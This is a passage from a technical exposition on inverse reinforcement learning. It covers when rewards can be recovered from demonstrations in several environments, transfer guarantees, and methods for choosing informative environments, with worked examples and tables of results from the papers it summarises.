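Principal angles between two environments' subspaces of potential shapings give a more general measure of how much the environments differ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The angles can be calculated from two matrices, each of which has as its columns perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the subspaces. The singular values of one matrix's transpose times the other matrix are the cosines of the angles.

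The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is zero only if the environments share some other shaping too, so the rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is greater than zero. In the two-state example, if we ignore constants, each environment's shapings form a line, and θ₂ is the ordinary angle between the two lines. Here is how it compares with the amount of data needed when the other environment is A:

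| Chance that a move succeeds | Heads for state 1 under r | θ₂ | Choices needed in each environment for a standard error of 0.1 in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (environment B) | 58.3% | 8.1° | 10,500 |
| 0.9 | 61.6% | 1.2° | 323,000 |
| 0.99 | 62.2% | 0.1° | 34 million |

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this geometry into a guarantee. Suppose the observer finds a reward under which each of two demonstrators loses at most ε̂. Then in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward loses at most

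ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

by the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the temperature and the range of possible rewards.

The proof has three steps. First, if a demonstrator loses at most ε̂ under the inferred reward, that reward lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of the flat region of rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy exactly. Second, applying this to both demonstrators gives a band around each flat region. In the two-state example these regions are lines, and the bands overlap in a rhombus, which is long and thin if the lines are almost parallel. Its furthest corner is √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward. Finally, the loss in a new environment is at most this distance squared, divided by 2η, which gives the formula.

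For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large. Changing p from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second environment multiplies the bound by 44, roughly in line with the 31-fold increase in the number of observations.

The other constants are very large. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, with n states and k actions, the paper finds

1/(ησ) = 2H² D n k^(2+H) e^(2RH/λ) / (λν²),

where H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, D is the greatest distance between two possible rewards, and ν is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy could spend in any state. For environments A and B, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a random starting state, this is about 890,000. Dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) raises it to about 180 million. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 everywhere, the observer would need a reward under which each demonstrator loses less than 6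 × 10⁻¹⁰. With γ = 0.9, 1/(ησ) alone would exceed 10¹⁸.

The paper also gives an algorithm that finds such a reward by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the total loss of K demonstrators. Its guarantee requires a number of demonstrations from each one proportional to K/ε̂², which is more than 10²⁰ for A and B. Yet a direct calculation gave a standard error of 0.1 from about 10,000 choices in each environment. The guarantee shows how the error depends on the angle, but it isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect. The paper describes its conditions as sufficient in the worst case and leaves open whether the constants can be improved.

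A less random demonstrator can be easier or harder to learn from, although the exponential term alone would make it harder. In A, estimating the advantage of 0.5 to a given accuracy takes about a seventh as many choices at λ = 0.2 as at λ = 1, because the demonstrator's preference is clearer. At λ = 0.05 it takes almost 100 times as many as at λ = 0.2, because the demonstrator heads for state 0 only once in about 22,000 choices. If the demonstrator instead maximises reward plus Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness that makes rare actions less rare, the dependence on H becomes polynomial rather than exponential.

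For more than two environments, the same guarantee holds with the largest θ₂ of any pair. This can be too pessimistic, because three environments can identify a reward even if no two of them do. Every pair then has a θ₂ of zero, so the bound is infinite.

### Demonstrations on a windy grid

One experiment tested the effect of the angle on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent could go up, down, left or right. The wind pushed the agent one cell further with a probability equal to the wind's strength. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Their environments are almost identical in a very light wind, and θ₂ grows as the wind gets stronger.

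The researchers used wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of 100 steps each. They repeated the experiment with ten random rewards, each assigning 1 or −1 to ten state-action pairs. Then they used the inferred rewards to plan in two new environments, one with a south wind of strength 1 and one with no wind but with the actions rearranged so that, for example, "right" moved the agent down.

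Stronger wind and more demonstrations both brought the inferred reward closer to the true one. Stronger wind also improved performance in both new environments, especially the one where the actions were swapped. A reward that assigns value to the actions themselves, as r′ does, is most misleading there. With little wind, the inferred reward depended heavily on where the algorithm started.

The experiment also confirmed that the method needs a lot of data. The algorithm is designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each state and took each action, so with few demonstrations it also fits their chance patterns. A reward with fewer free parameters would reduce this overfitting.

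### Moving a reward to a similar environment

Similarity between environments makes it harder to identify a reward but easier to reuse one. Suppose an observer has watched a single demonstrator, and let θ_max be the largest principal angle between its environment and a new one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the loss in the new environment is at most

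(2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }.

More demonstrations can shrink the first term, but the second remains because a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

For example, suppose an observer who has seen only A infers r′ when the true reward is r. If moves in the new environment succeed 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the observer will predict a 62.2% probability that the demonstrator heads for state 1, while the true probability is 61.6%. In B the true probability is 58.3%, so the error is larger. Demonstrations in the p = 0.9 environment would therefore do little to distinguish r from r′, but the observer can predict behaviour there fairly well from A alone.

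The factor D² matters because even a small angle can produce a large error when rewards are extreme. One reward that fits the behaviour in A makes state 1 worth 20 more than state 0 but penalises the demonstrator for heading there. Under this reward, with p = 0.9, the demonstrator would head for state 1 only 49% of the time.

If two environments have similar transition probabilities, all the angles between them are small, but small angles don't imply similar transition probabilities. In the example of the reversed reward, the chance of going to state 0 is 75% in one environment and about 25% in the other, but θ₂ is tiny when β is tiny. The demonstrator has almost no control in either environment, so the two environments' potential shapings are almost the same.

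### Errors in the transition probabilities

The observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities, which can make the rank condition misleading. Suppose the two environments are identical, but the observer estimates their transition probabilities from separate records. Sampling errors will make the estimates differ, and the estimated matrix will almost always satisfy the rank condition.

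Rolland and colleagues provide a safer test. Suppose each estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most δ, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. The observer calculates the second-smallest singular value of the matrix in the rank condition, using the estimates. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) If it is greater than

δ √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂),

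where k is the number of actions, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition. The errors are too small to have turned a zero into a number that large. If the estimates fail this test, the true environments may still be suitable, but the observer can't be sure without more data.

In the two-state example, the threshold is δ. The second-smallest singular value is 0.129 for A and B, where p is 0.5, but 0.023 if p is 0.9. Rolland and colleagues show that the error δ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observed transitions. Confirming that the pair with p = 0.9 is suitable therefore takes about 32 times as many transitions as for the pair with p = 0.5.

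Passing the test doesn't remove the effect of the errors on the inferred reward, and this effect is also greater when the environments are similar. Suppose the observer knows both policies exactly but underestimates the chance that a move succeeds in the second environment by 0.05. If the true probability is 0.55 and the observer assumes 0.5, the formula gives y = 0.94 instead of 1. If the true probability is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.9, it gives y = 0.74, which is about halfway from r to r′.

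### Learning at a faster rate

If the required number of demonstrations is proportional to 1/ε̂², making the demonstrator's loss ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many demonstrations. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that this reduction requires only about ten times as many if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their result covers a single environment with a fixed number of steps.

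The improvement comes from the loss being approximately quadratic near its minimum. With n demonstrations, the errors in the average feature totals are typically proportional to 1/√n, and so are the resulting errors in the weights. An error in the weights increases the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error, so the increase is typically proportional to 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this argument rigorous by showing that the curvature of the loss cannot change too abruptly as the weights change.

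The error also depends on an effective dimension, which replaces the number of features. If the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, the effective dimension equals λ times the number of features. Then no method can improve on the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if the observer already knows the approximate weights. If transitions are random, chance variation in the feature totals can make the effective dimension larger. Maximum likelihood might avoid this extra error, but it has local optima, so it is still unknown whether any practical method can reach the best possible accuracy in a random environment.

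The new theorem also doesn't assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. That assumption introduces the factor 1/ν² into the earlier guarantee, and this factor becomes very large if a policy could almost entirely avoid some state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require only that every change to the weights would affect behaviour.

But a faster rate doesn't make similar environments informative. The theorem measures errors in the reward by how much they affect behaviour, so an error that has little effect on behaviour can remain large. If the curvature in some direction is a hundred times smaller, the bound on the squared error in that direction is a hundred times larger. The theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which is higher when the curvature is small. Villin and colleagues build on this analysis for several environments. By choosing which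 environments to observe, they achieve a transfer error of order 1/n, regardless of how many are available.

### From one environment to a given target

An observer with demonstrations from only one environment may need a policy for another specific environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for an observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities of either environment but has records of what happened in both. The records from the target environment can come from any behaviour and needn't include rewards. To choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the observer fixes the average reward in each state under some known policy. This method generalises economists' anchor actions.

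The obvious method, which Hao and colleagues call the modular approach, is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the target environment. However, the fitted solution usually doesn't satisfy the equations for the first environment exactly, and the discrepancy becomes an error in the reward used for planning. Their coupled approach solves the equations for both environments together. The equations for the target then include a correction that, to a first approximation, cancels the effect of the discrepancy on the reward.

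Errors in the estimated transition probabilities still affect both approaches. The coupled approach also has to solve a larger problem, so it isn't always better with limited data. For both, Hao and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated action values in the target environment is at most C₁/√n₁ + C₂/√n₂, where C₁ and C₂ are constants and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observed transitions in the two environments. The bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of this bound, so halving the bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data from each environment.

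They tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target environment had altered transition probabilities, a different discount factor and a different temperature. It supplied 25,000 episodes of 20 steps, while the demonstrations came from between 2,500 and 12,500 episodes. The results with the fewest demonstrations and a target temperature of 0.05 were:

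| Method | Policy's loss in the target | Squared error of action values | Squared error of state values | Squared error of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Coupled, as a correction to the modular solution | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.4 | 18.62 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.7 | 4.76 |

The coupled approach made the estimated state values much more accurate, but it improved the policy by less than 2%. The improvement may have been small because an error that raises the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount doesn't affect the policy. The second method had by far the least accurate reward, yet its policy was as good as the third method's. Hao and colleagues trace its reward error largely to poor estimates for the no-treatment action, which they used as the anchor, so the error spread to the rewards of the other actions.

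These guarantees assume that the anchor is correct. If an observer of environment A wrongly assumes that "stay" always has zero reward, as in the earlier example, more data will only make the observer more certain of a wrong prediction for B.

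## A perfectly optimal agent in environments chosen by the observer

So far the observer has mostly had to take the environments as given. A psychologist studying a mouse can do more, because the psychologist can rebuild the maze. Amin and Singh analysed this situation in 2016, five years before Cao and colleagues proved their theorem about two environments. Their demonstrator is always optimal, so it makes no mistakes for the observer to count. Its reward depends only on the state. (They pay the reward for arriving in a state instead of for being there, but for an optimal demonstrator this only changes the units.)

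### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They call this ambiguity representational. The observer can remove it by rescaling every reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

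An indifferent demonstrator may happen to behave like one with preferences, so Amin and Singh require only that a method recover the rescaled reward of every demonstrator that isn't indifferent.

Each observed policy gives the linear inequalities that Ng and Russell derived. Together with an upper and a lower limit on each state's reward, these inequalities define a polytope, a flat-sided region in a space with one dimension per state. A second environment gives a second polytope, and the true reward lies in their overlap. The overlap never shrinks to a single point, because constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities.

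In one of their examples, a mouse always takes the shortest path to cell x of a maze. It may also value cell y, which lies on one of these paths. A second maze shows that the mouse does value y. In a third, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the mouse goes to y. If it then stays there, only x and y have rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

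### Searching with gambles

An observer who can choose any transitions needs only a few environments. Suppose a cat gets a reward of 5 in the attic, 8 in the hall, 11 in the study and 15 in the kitchen. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these rewards are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Amin and Singh's method recovers the rescaled rewards in two stages, using two actions.

The first stage finds the best and worst rooms. The observer pairs the rooms and lets the cat either stay or move to the other room in the pair, so each pair is a copy of environment A. Suppose the observer pairs the attic with the hall and the study with the kitchen, and the cat settles in the hall or the kitchen. In a second environment, the observer pairs the hall with the kitchen and the attic with the study. There the cat shows that it prefers the kitchen to the hall and the study to the attic, so the kitchen is the best room and the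 attic is the worst.

The second stage places the other rooms between these two. The observer makes the kitchen and the attic impossible to leave. In the hall and the study, one action keeps the cat where it is. The other is a gamble that sends it to the kitchen with probability p and to the attic otherwise. The cat gambles if the room's rescaled reward is below p and stays if it is above. The observer starts with p = 0.5 and then halves the remaining range each time, using a separate p for each room:

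| Environment | p in the hall | Choice in the hall | Hall's reward | p in the study | Choice in the study | Study's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Fifth | 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |

After six environments of this kind, each range is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value.

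Adding rooms requires few extra environments, because each environment tests every room at once. Finding the best of d rooms takes about log₂ d environments, since each one halves the number of candidates. The observer can look for the worst room at the same time, among the rooms that lost their first comparison. The second stage takes about log₂(1/ε) environments for an error of at most ε, regardless of the number of rooms. The total is O(log(d/ε)). With 1,024 rooms and an error of 0.01, the observer needs 16 environments.

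The number of observations grows faster than this, because the observer has to see what the cat does in every room of every environment. The cat must also respond optimally to each new set of transitions, even when staying and gambling are almost equally good.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an observer could impose any transitions, so they also study an observer who can try only a few environments from a fixed menu. They measure progress by how much of the feasible set's volume an experiment removes, and the observer can weight this volume by how plausible each reward is. Before each experiment, their greedy algorithm computes the least volume that each environment could remove, given the rewards that are still possible. It then picks the environment for which this minimum is largest.

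The algorithm looks only one step ahead, but it does nearly as well as the best possible plan because experiments have diminishing returns. An environment that would rule out many rewards now may rule out fewer later, when some of them are already gone. Suppose the best plan is guaranteed to remove a volume V* in n experiments. While the greedy algorithm falls short of V*, some environment is guaranteed to remove at least 1/n of the shortfall. Each step therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/n, which is less than e^(−1/n), so after n ln(V*/ε) steps the shortfall is at most ε. Getting within 1% of V* takes at most about 4.6n experiments.

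Volume is a weak measure of success when there are many states. With 100 states, a region with 1% of the original volume can still be 95% as wide in every direction. To narrow every reward to a tenth of its original range, ε has to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original volume, and the guaranteed limit on the number of experiments is then 230 times the number in the best plan.

Amin and Singh tested the algorithm in a simulation inspired by behavioural psychology. A mouse lived in a 10 × 10 maze, and the experimenter could change only the walls. One random cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had none, with γ = 0.8. The exact volumes were too hard to compute, so in each round the algorithm compared ten random mazes using 1,000 rewards sampled from the feasible set. To pick one reward from those that remained, they adapted Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, with a penalty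 on large rewards. The results, averaged over 20 simulations in which the observer saw the mouse's whole policy, were:

| Choice of mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error in any cell's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Random | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result was the best from 100 random mazes with a range of penalties. Random selection seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical mazes provided no more information about the reward. The greedy algorithm was still improving after 25 rounds.

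The observer could not have estimated the rewards this accurately from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not reveal their scale. The observer also knew that no reward exceeded 10, and the widest-margin rule favours rewards as large as the limits allow. The penalty also favours rewards of zero, which was the true reward in 94 of the cells.

### Correcting a machine as it works

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own environment and a known reward b(s), which is added to the person's unknown reward r(s). For a self-driving car, b might reward parking in a tight space, while r covers general principles such as not boxing in other cars. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy earns on average over ε less per step than the best policy, the person counts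 it as a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

The known task rewards let an observer measure the scale of r. Suppose an optimal demonstrator in environment A gets a reward of 1 for being in state 1. If a task imposes a penalty of 0.9 for each step in state 1, the demonstrator still goes there. If the penalty is 1.1, it stays away. The penalty at which its behaviour changes gives the reward in the units of b. Amin and colleagues prove that only the constant then remains ambiguous. Some later papers do not mention this difference from the 2016 result. Cao and colleagues describe both papers as leaving the scale and the constant open, while Rolland and colleagues describe both as leaving only the constant open.

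If the machine can choose the tasks, it can run this test on every state at once. It always uses an environment where the demonstrator can either stay in its current state or move to a fixed reference state, and it varies only the task rewards. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state. If every state's reward is within 1 of the reference state's, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate them all to within 0.01, however many states there are.

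An adversary who chooses the tasks could repeat one task forever, and the machine might never learn the reward. But it wouldn't need to, because it could copy the first demonstration. When an adversary chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes the machine makes instead of the error in its estimate of the reward.

Their algorithm maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is sure to contain the true reward, and plans as if its centre c were the true reward. Suppose the resulting policy is a mistake. Let x list the share of discounted time that this policy spends in each state, and let x* be the same list for the demonstration. The demonstration is better by the true reward, so (r + b)·(x* − x) > ε. The machine's policy is at least as good by the reward it planned with, so (c + b)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

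(r − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The algorithm discards the half on the other side and encloses the rest in the smallest possible new ellipsoid.

Let d now be one less than the number of states, since the reference state's reward is fixed at zero. Each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink indefinitely, because the algorithm never discards a reward that is within ε/2 of the true one in every state. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

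2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For ε = 0.01, this allows 23 mistakes with two states and 1,276 with ten.

In the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary can ask about one state at a time and set the task reward so that, given the information so far, staying and leaving are equally likely to be right. The machine is then wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range of possible rewards for only one state. A machine that chooses its own tasks can get answers for all the states from a single demonstration.

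Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that can choose the task rewards but not the environment. It can learn the reward only if policies differ enough in how often they visit each state. The weather in the earlier example does not meet this condition, because the share of sunny days is the same under every policy.

A person would usually demonstrate a single run of behaviour, which depends on luck as well as the person's choices. In this version, the person starts from the state where the machine erred, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The machine averages a batch of these runs before cutting the ellipsoid. The bound on the number of mistakes rises to roughly d²/ε², so dividing ε by ten multiplies the bound by about a hundred.

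*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) extended the ellipsoid method to rewards and transitions that depend on known circumstances, such as a patient's age and weight. The extended method also allows the demonstrator's reward to vary slightly over time.

Counting only the mistakes larger than ε ignores small losses that may continue forever. Later papers instead measure regret, the total value the machine loses. They study choices whose value is a weighted sum with unknown weights, just as a policy's value is the sum of its visits to each state, weighted by the unknown rewards. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, give the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then sees which one the driver takes. They bound the regret over T rounds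 by O(d log T), where d is the number of weights, and also give a bound that does not depend on T but grows exponentially with d.

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, achieved the O(d log T) bound with a faster algorithm and proved that regret of order d is unavoidable. Their method also works with an imperfect demonstrator, with additional regret that grows with the square root of the demonstrator's total losses. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, showed that the total number of mistakes, counting even the smallest, can stay below a limit that doesn't depend on T, provided that for some set of weights the demonstrated choice always beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

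### Inequalities and equations

An optimal demonstrator's choices show only which action is best, while the frequencies of a noisy demonstrator's choices also show how much better it is, in units of λ. If a noisy demonstrator with a state-only reward heads for state 1 of environment A 62.2% of the time, the rewards of the two states differ by λ. The observer gets the scale by assuming that λ is known. Amin and colleagues instead use the task reward as their unit, and the observer does know the task reward.

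Because a noisy demonstrator's choices give equations, two suitable environments can determine its reward up to a constant, even if nobody designed them for this purpose. An optimal demonstrator's choices usually give only inequalities, so the observer usually has to keep adjusting the environment to bring the demonstrator closer to indifference, where the inequalities amount to an equation. For example, if the cat is indifferent between the hall and a gamble with p = 0.3, the hall's rescaled reward is 0.3.

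However, an optimal demonstrator with a clear preference reveals its choice in a state the first time the observer sees it act there. Estimating a noisy demonstrator's action frequencies takes much longer, as the earlier calculation for environments A and B showed.

Inequalities are also less useful for detecting a false assumption. Suppose a demonstrator likes the actions themselves, as under r′, but the observer assumes that its reward depends only on the state. In environment A, an optimal demonstrator goes to state 1 and stays there. If "stay" and "move" swap their effects, it goes to state 0 and stays there. A constant reward satisfies the inequalities from both environments, so the observer could conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent. A noisy demonstrator with the same reward would choose state 1 with probability 62.2% in environment A and 37.8% after the swap, and no state-only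 reward fits both figures.

The entropy model gives equations because it specifies exactly how often the demonstrator makes mistakes of each size. A model that only allows for mistakes still gives inequalities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that they know how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Each demonstrator then gives a linear constraint, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

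## Choosing environments for a noisy demonstrator

Amin and Singh designed environments for a demonstrator that never makes mistakes. An observer has to watch a noisy demonstrator for much longer, and in an uninformative environment the extra demonstrations are wasted. Changing the environment is often easier than collecting more demonstrations. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics lab, which can alter the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The observer then has to decide which environment to use next, given what the demonstrator has done so far.

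### Where the current guess could fail worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the environment where the observer's present knowledge would lead to the worst decisions. The observer starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The Bayesian regret of a policy π in an environment with transitions T is

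BR(T,π) = E_r[ V*(r,T) − V^π(r,T) ],

where V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve, and the average is over the rewards the observer still considers possible. For each environment, the observer finds the policy with the smallest regret. The next demonstration takes place in the environment where this smallest regret is largest:

max_T min_π BR(T,π).

As with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, the policy with the smallest regret is optimal for the average of the possible rewards. If the maximum of this regret across the environments on the menu is zero, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them. The observer can then stop, even if several rewards are still possible.

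Suppose an observer has seen the two-state demonstrator in environment A and thinks that r and r′ are equally likely. Under r, the demonstrator gets 1 for being in state 1. Under r′, it gets 0.5 for choosing "move" in state 0 or "stay" in state 1. The observer could next use A again, B, or a version of A in which the two actions have swapped effects. In A and B, the same policy is best under both rewards, so the regret is zero. In the swapped environment, a policy that is best under one reward has a regret of 1 under the other, and no policy has an average regret below 0.5. The observer should therefore choose the swapped environment. B could also distinguish r from r′, but in B the distinction makes no difference to an observer who only wants to plan well.

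Kleine Buening and colleagues considered only rewards that depend on the state. They extended two existing methods to learn from several environments at once. One of them, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, needs little change because the demonstrations in different environments are independent given the reward, so the observer can multiply their probabilities. In this version, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Q is the ordinary optimal value instead of the soft one, so the demonstrator plans without accounting for mistakes it may make later.

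The second method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Its extension to several environments uses one reward function g for all of them but a separate shaping function h for each, because h stands for the soft value, which depends on the transitions. It gives a single estimate of the reward instead of a distribution. To compute a regret, the researchers fitted a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and treated these rewards as equally likely. They then looked for the environment where acting on the reward fitted to all the demonstrations gave the highest average regret under the separate rewards.

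The Bayesian version was tested on a maze with three goals, worth 1 each, and patches of lava, worth −1. The observer could add or move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, the method had found all three goals and most of the lava. An observer who used one maze throughout found only the goal nearest the start, since the demonstrator had no reason to visit the others. Mazes with randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals either.

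The adversarial version faced a continuous maze and three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied. There were 20 environments for demonstrations and ten others for testing. Each method saw 50 demonstrations, and those that learned from several environments used five of the 20, or ten in the maze. The scores in the test environments, where 100 is the demonstrator's performance and 0 is that of a random policy, were:

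| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the demonstrator's policy | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, randomly chosen environments did as well as carefully chosen ones, so all of the improvement over a single environment came from using several. Choosing them by regret seems to have helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but the averages are over only five and ten runs and the standard errors are large. Swimmer is also an odd test of transfer, because a copied policy did better there than any inferred reward. Choosing by regret also takes a lot of computation, since the number of planning problems grows with the square of the number of rounds.

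### Unpredictable behaviour and informative behaviour

In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) generate environments using an information-theoretic rule. They report that the rule finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning. Villin and colleagues describe it as maximising the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour. The idea is that an observer should learn from watching behaviour it can't predict.

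Maximising the entropy of the observer's prediction is exactly right for a demonstrator that always acts optimally and never has to break a tie, because its actions are hard to predict only when the observer doesn't know the reward. A noisy demonstrator's actions are hard to predict even when the observer does know the reward. Suppose an observer thinks the reward for being in state 1 is equally likely to be 1 or 2. In environment A, the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 62.2% if the reward is 1 and 73.1% if it is 2. The observer's prediction is the average, 67.7%, which has an entropy of 0.63. In an environment where the actions have no effect, the demonstrator chooses at random whichever reward is correct, and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two actions. Maximising entropy would therefore select the environment that can't distinguish the two rewards.

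Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in an experiment in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated demonstrator moved around a 6 × 6 grid with a goal, three kinds of terrain whose penalties the observer did not know, and a "jail" cell that the demonstrator could not leave. The observer chose where each demonstration started. Using an entropy rule from earlier work, the observer started every demonstration in the jail, where the demonstrator acted at random, and so learned nothing. On 7 × 7 grids with random rewards, the same rule at first did better than random choice but then stopped improving, probably because most of the remaining entropy came from the demonstrator's noise.

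The remedy is to subtract that noise. The expected information gain of an environment is

(entropy of the predicted behaviour) − (average entropy of the behaviour if the reward were known).

In the example, this is about 0.007 per choice for environment A and zero for the environment where actions have no effect. Bajgar and colleagues found that choosing by information gain beat random choice and the entropy rule on both kinds of grid. They varied only the starting cell, but the formula also applies to choosing transition probabilities. Its drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to draw many possible rewards for every candidate environment, solve the decision problem for each reward, and simulate demonstrations from each solution. Allocating the simulations more carefully gave the same accuracy with about half the computation.

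### Information as curvature

None of these methods came with a bound on how many demonstrations it would need. Villin and colleagues gave one in November 2026, for a demonstrator that follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly. The observer has a fixed set of environments and chooses one in each of n rounds, seeing m demonstrations each time. The aim is to learn a reward that works in all of them, measured by the largest loss from planning with it in any one of them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ(s,a), and each demonstration lasts a fixed number of steps, without discounting.

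Their measure of information comes from the optimal value V_i(θ), which is the total reward plus entropy bonus that the demonstrator expects in environment i. If one of the weights rises slightly, this value rises in proportion to the expected total of the corresponding feature. The slope of V_i therefore describes the demonstrator's behaviour, and its curvature describes how fast the behaviour changes as the reward changes. Let J_i be the matrix of second derivatives of V_i. For a change to the weights in the direction u,

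uᵀJ_i u = (1/λ) E[ Σ_t α_u(s_t,a_t)² ],

where α_u(s,a) is how much more the action a gains from the change than the demonstrator's average action in state s does, counting later rewards. If every action gains equally, the curvature is zero. The behaviour then stays the same, and no number of demonstrations can reveal whether the change is present.

When there are two actions, the information in a single choice is the curvature q(1 − q)Δ²/λ, where q is the probability that the demonstrator takes one of them and Δ is how much the change to the reward raises that action's advantage. In A, changing r to r′ leaves the advantage of heading for state 1 at 0.5, so Δ = 0 and the choice gives no information. In B, the advantage rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the information is 0.243 × (1/6)², or about 0.007. In the swapped environment, it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the information is 0.235. One choice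 in the swapped environment therefore gives as much information for telling these two rewards apart as about 35 choices in B.

The directions with non-zero curvature make up the environment's identifiable subspace. It excludes potential shaping and reward changes in states the demonstrator can't reach. (With a known deadline, shaping can affect the last few steps, but these are a small part of a long demonstration.) The subspace is the same for every θ, so the observer can find it before seeing any demonstrations by calculating the curvature for a demonstrator that acts at random.

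After each round, the observer fits one reward to all the demonstrations using the feature-matching method described earlier. Randomness in the transitions can push the weights in directions the environment gives no information about, so Villin and colleagues modify the method by projecting each environment's feature totals onto its identifiable subspace.

### Choosing the next environment

Information adds up over rounds. Let J be the sum of the matrices J_i for all the rounds so far. The likely error in the estimated reward is small in directions where J is large and may still be large elsewhere. Villin and colleagues score each environment by

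g_i = max_u ( uᵀJ_i u / uᵀJu ),

where u ranges over all the directions that some environment on the menu can identify. This is the greatest ratio, in any direction, between the information that another round in environment i would add and the information already collected. The observer then chooses the environment with the highest score.

The score also bounds the loss from using the estimated reward. In each environment, this loss grows with the square of the error in the reward, measured by how much that error affects behaviour there. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss in environment i is at most g_iβ², where β² depends on the total amount of data but not on the environment. Choosing the highest score therefore means observing the demonstrator where the current estimate has the weakest guarantee. Like the regret rule, this selects environments where the estimate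 may fail, but it doesn't need a probability distribution over rewards.

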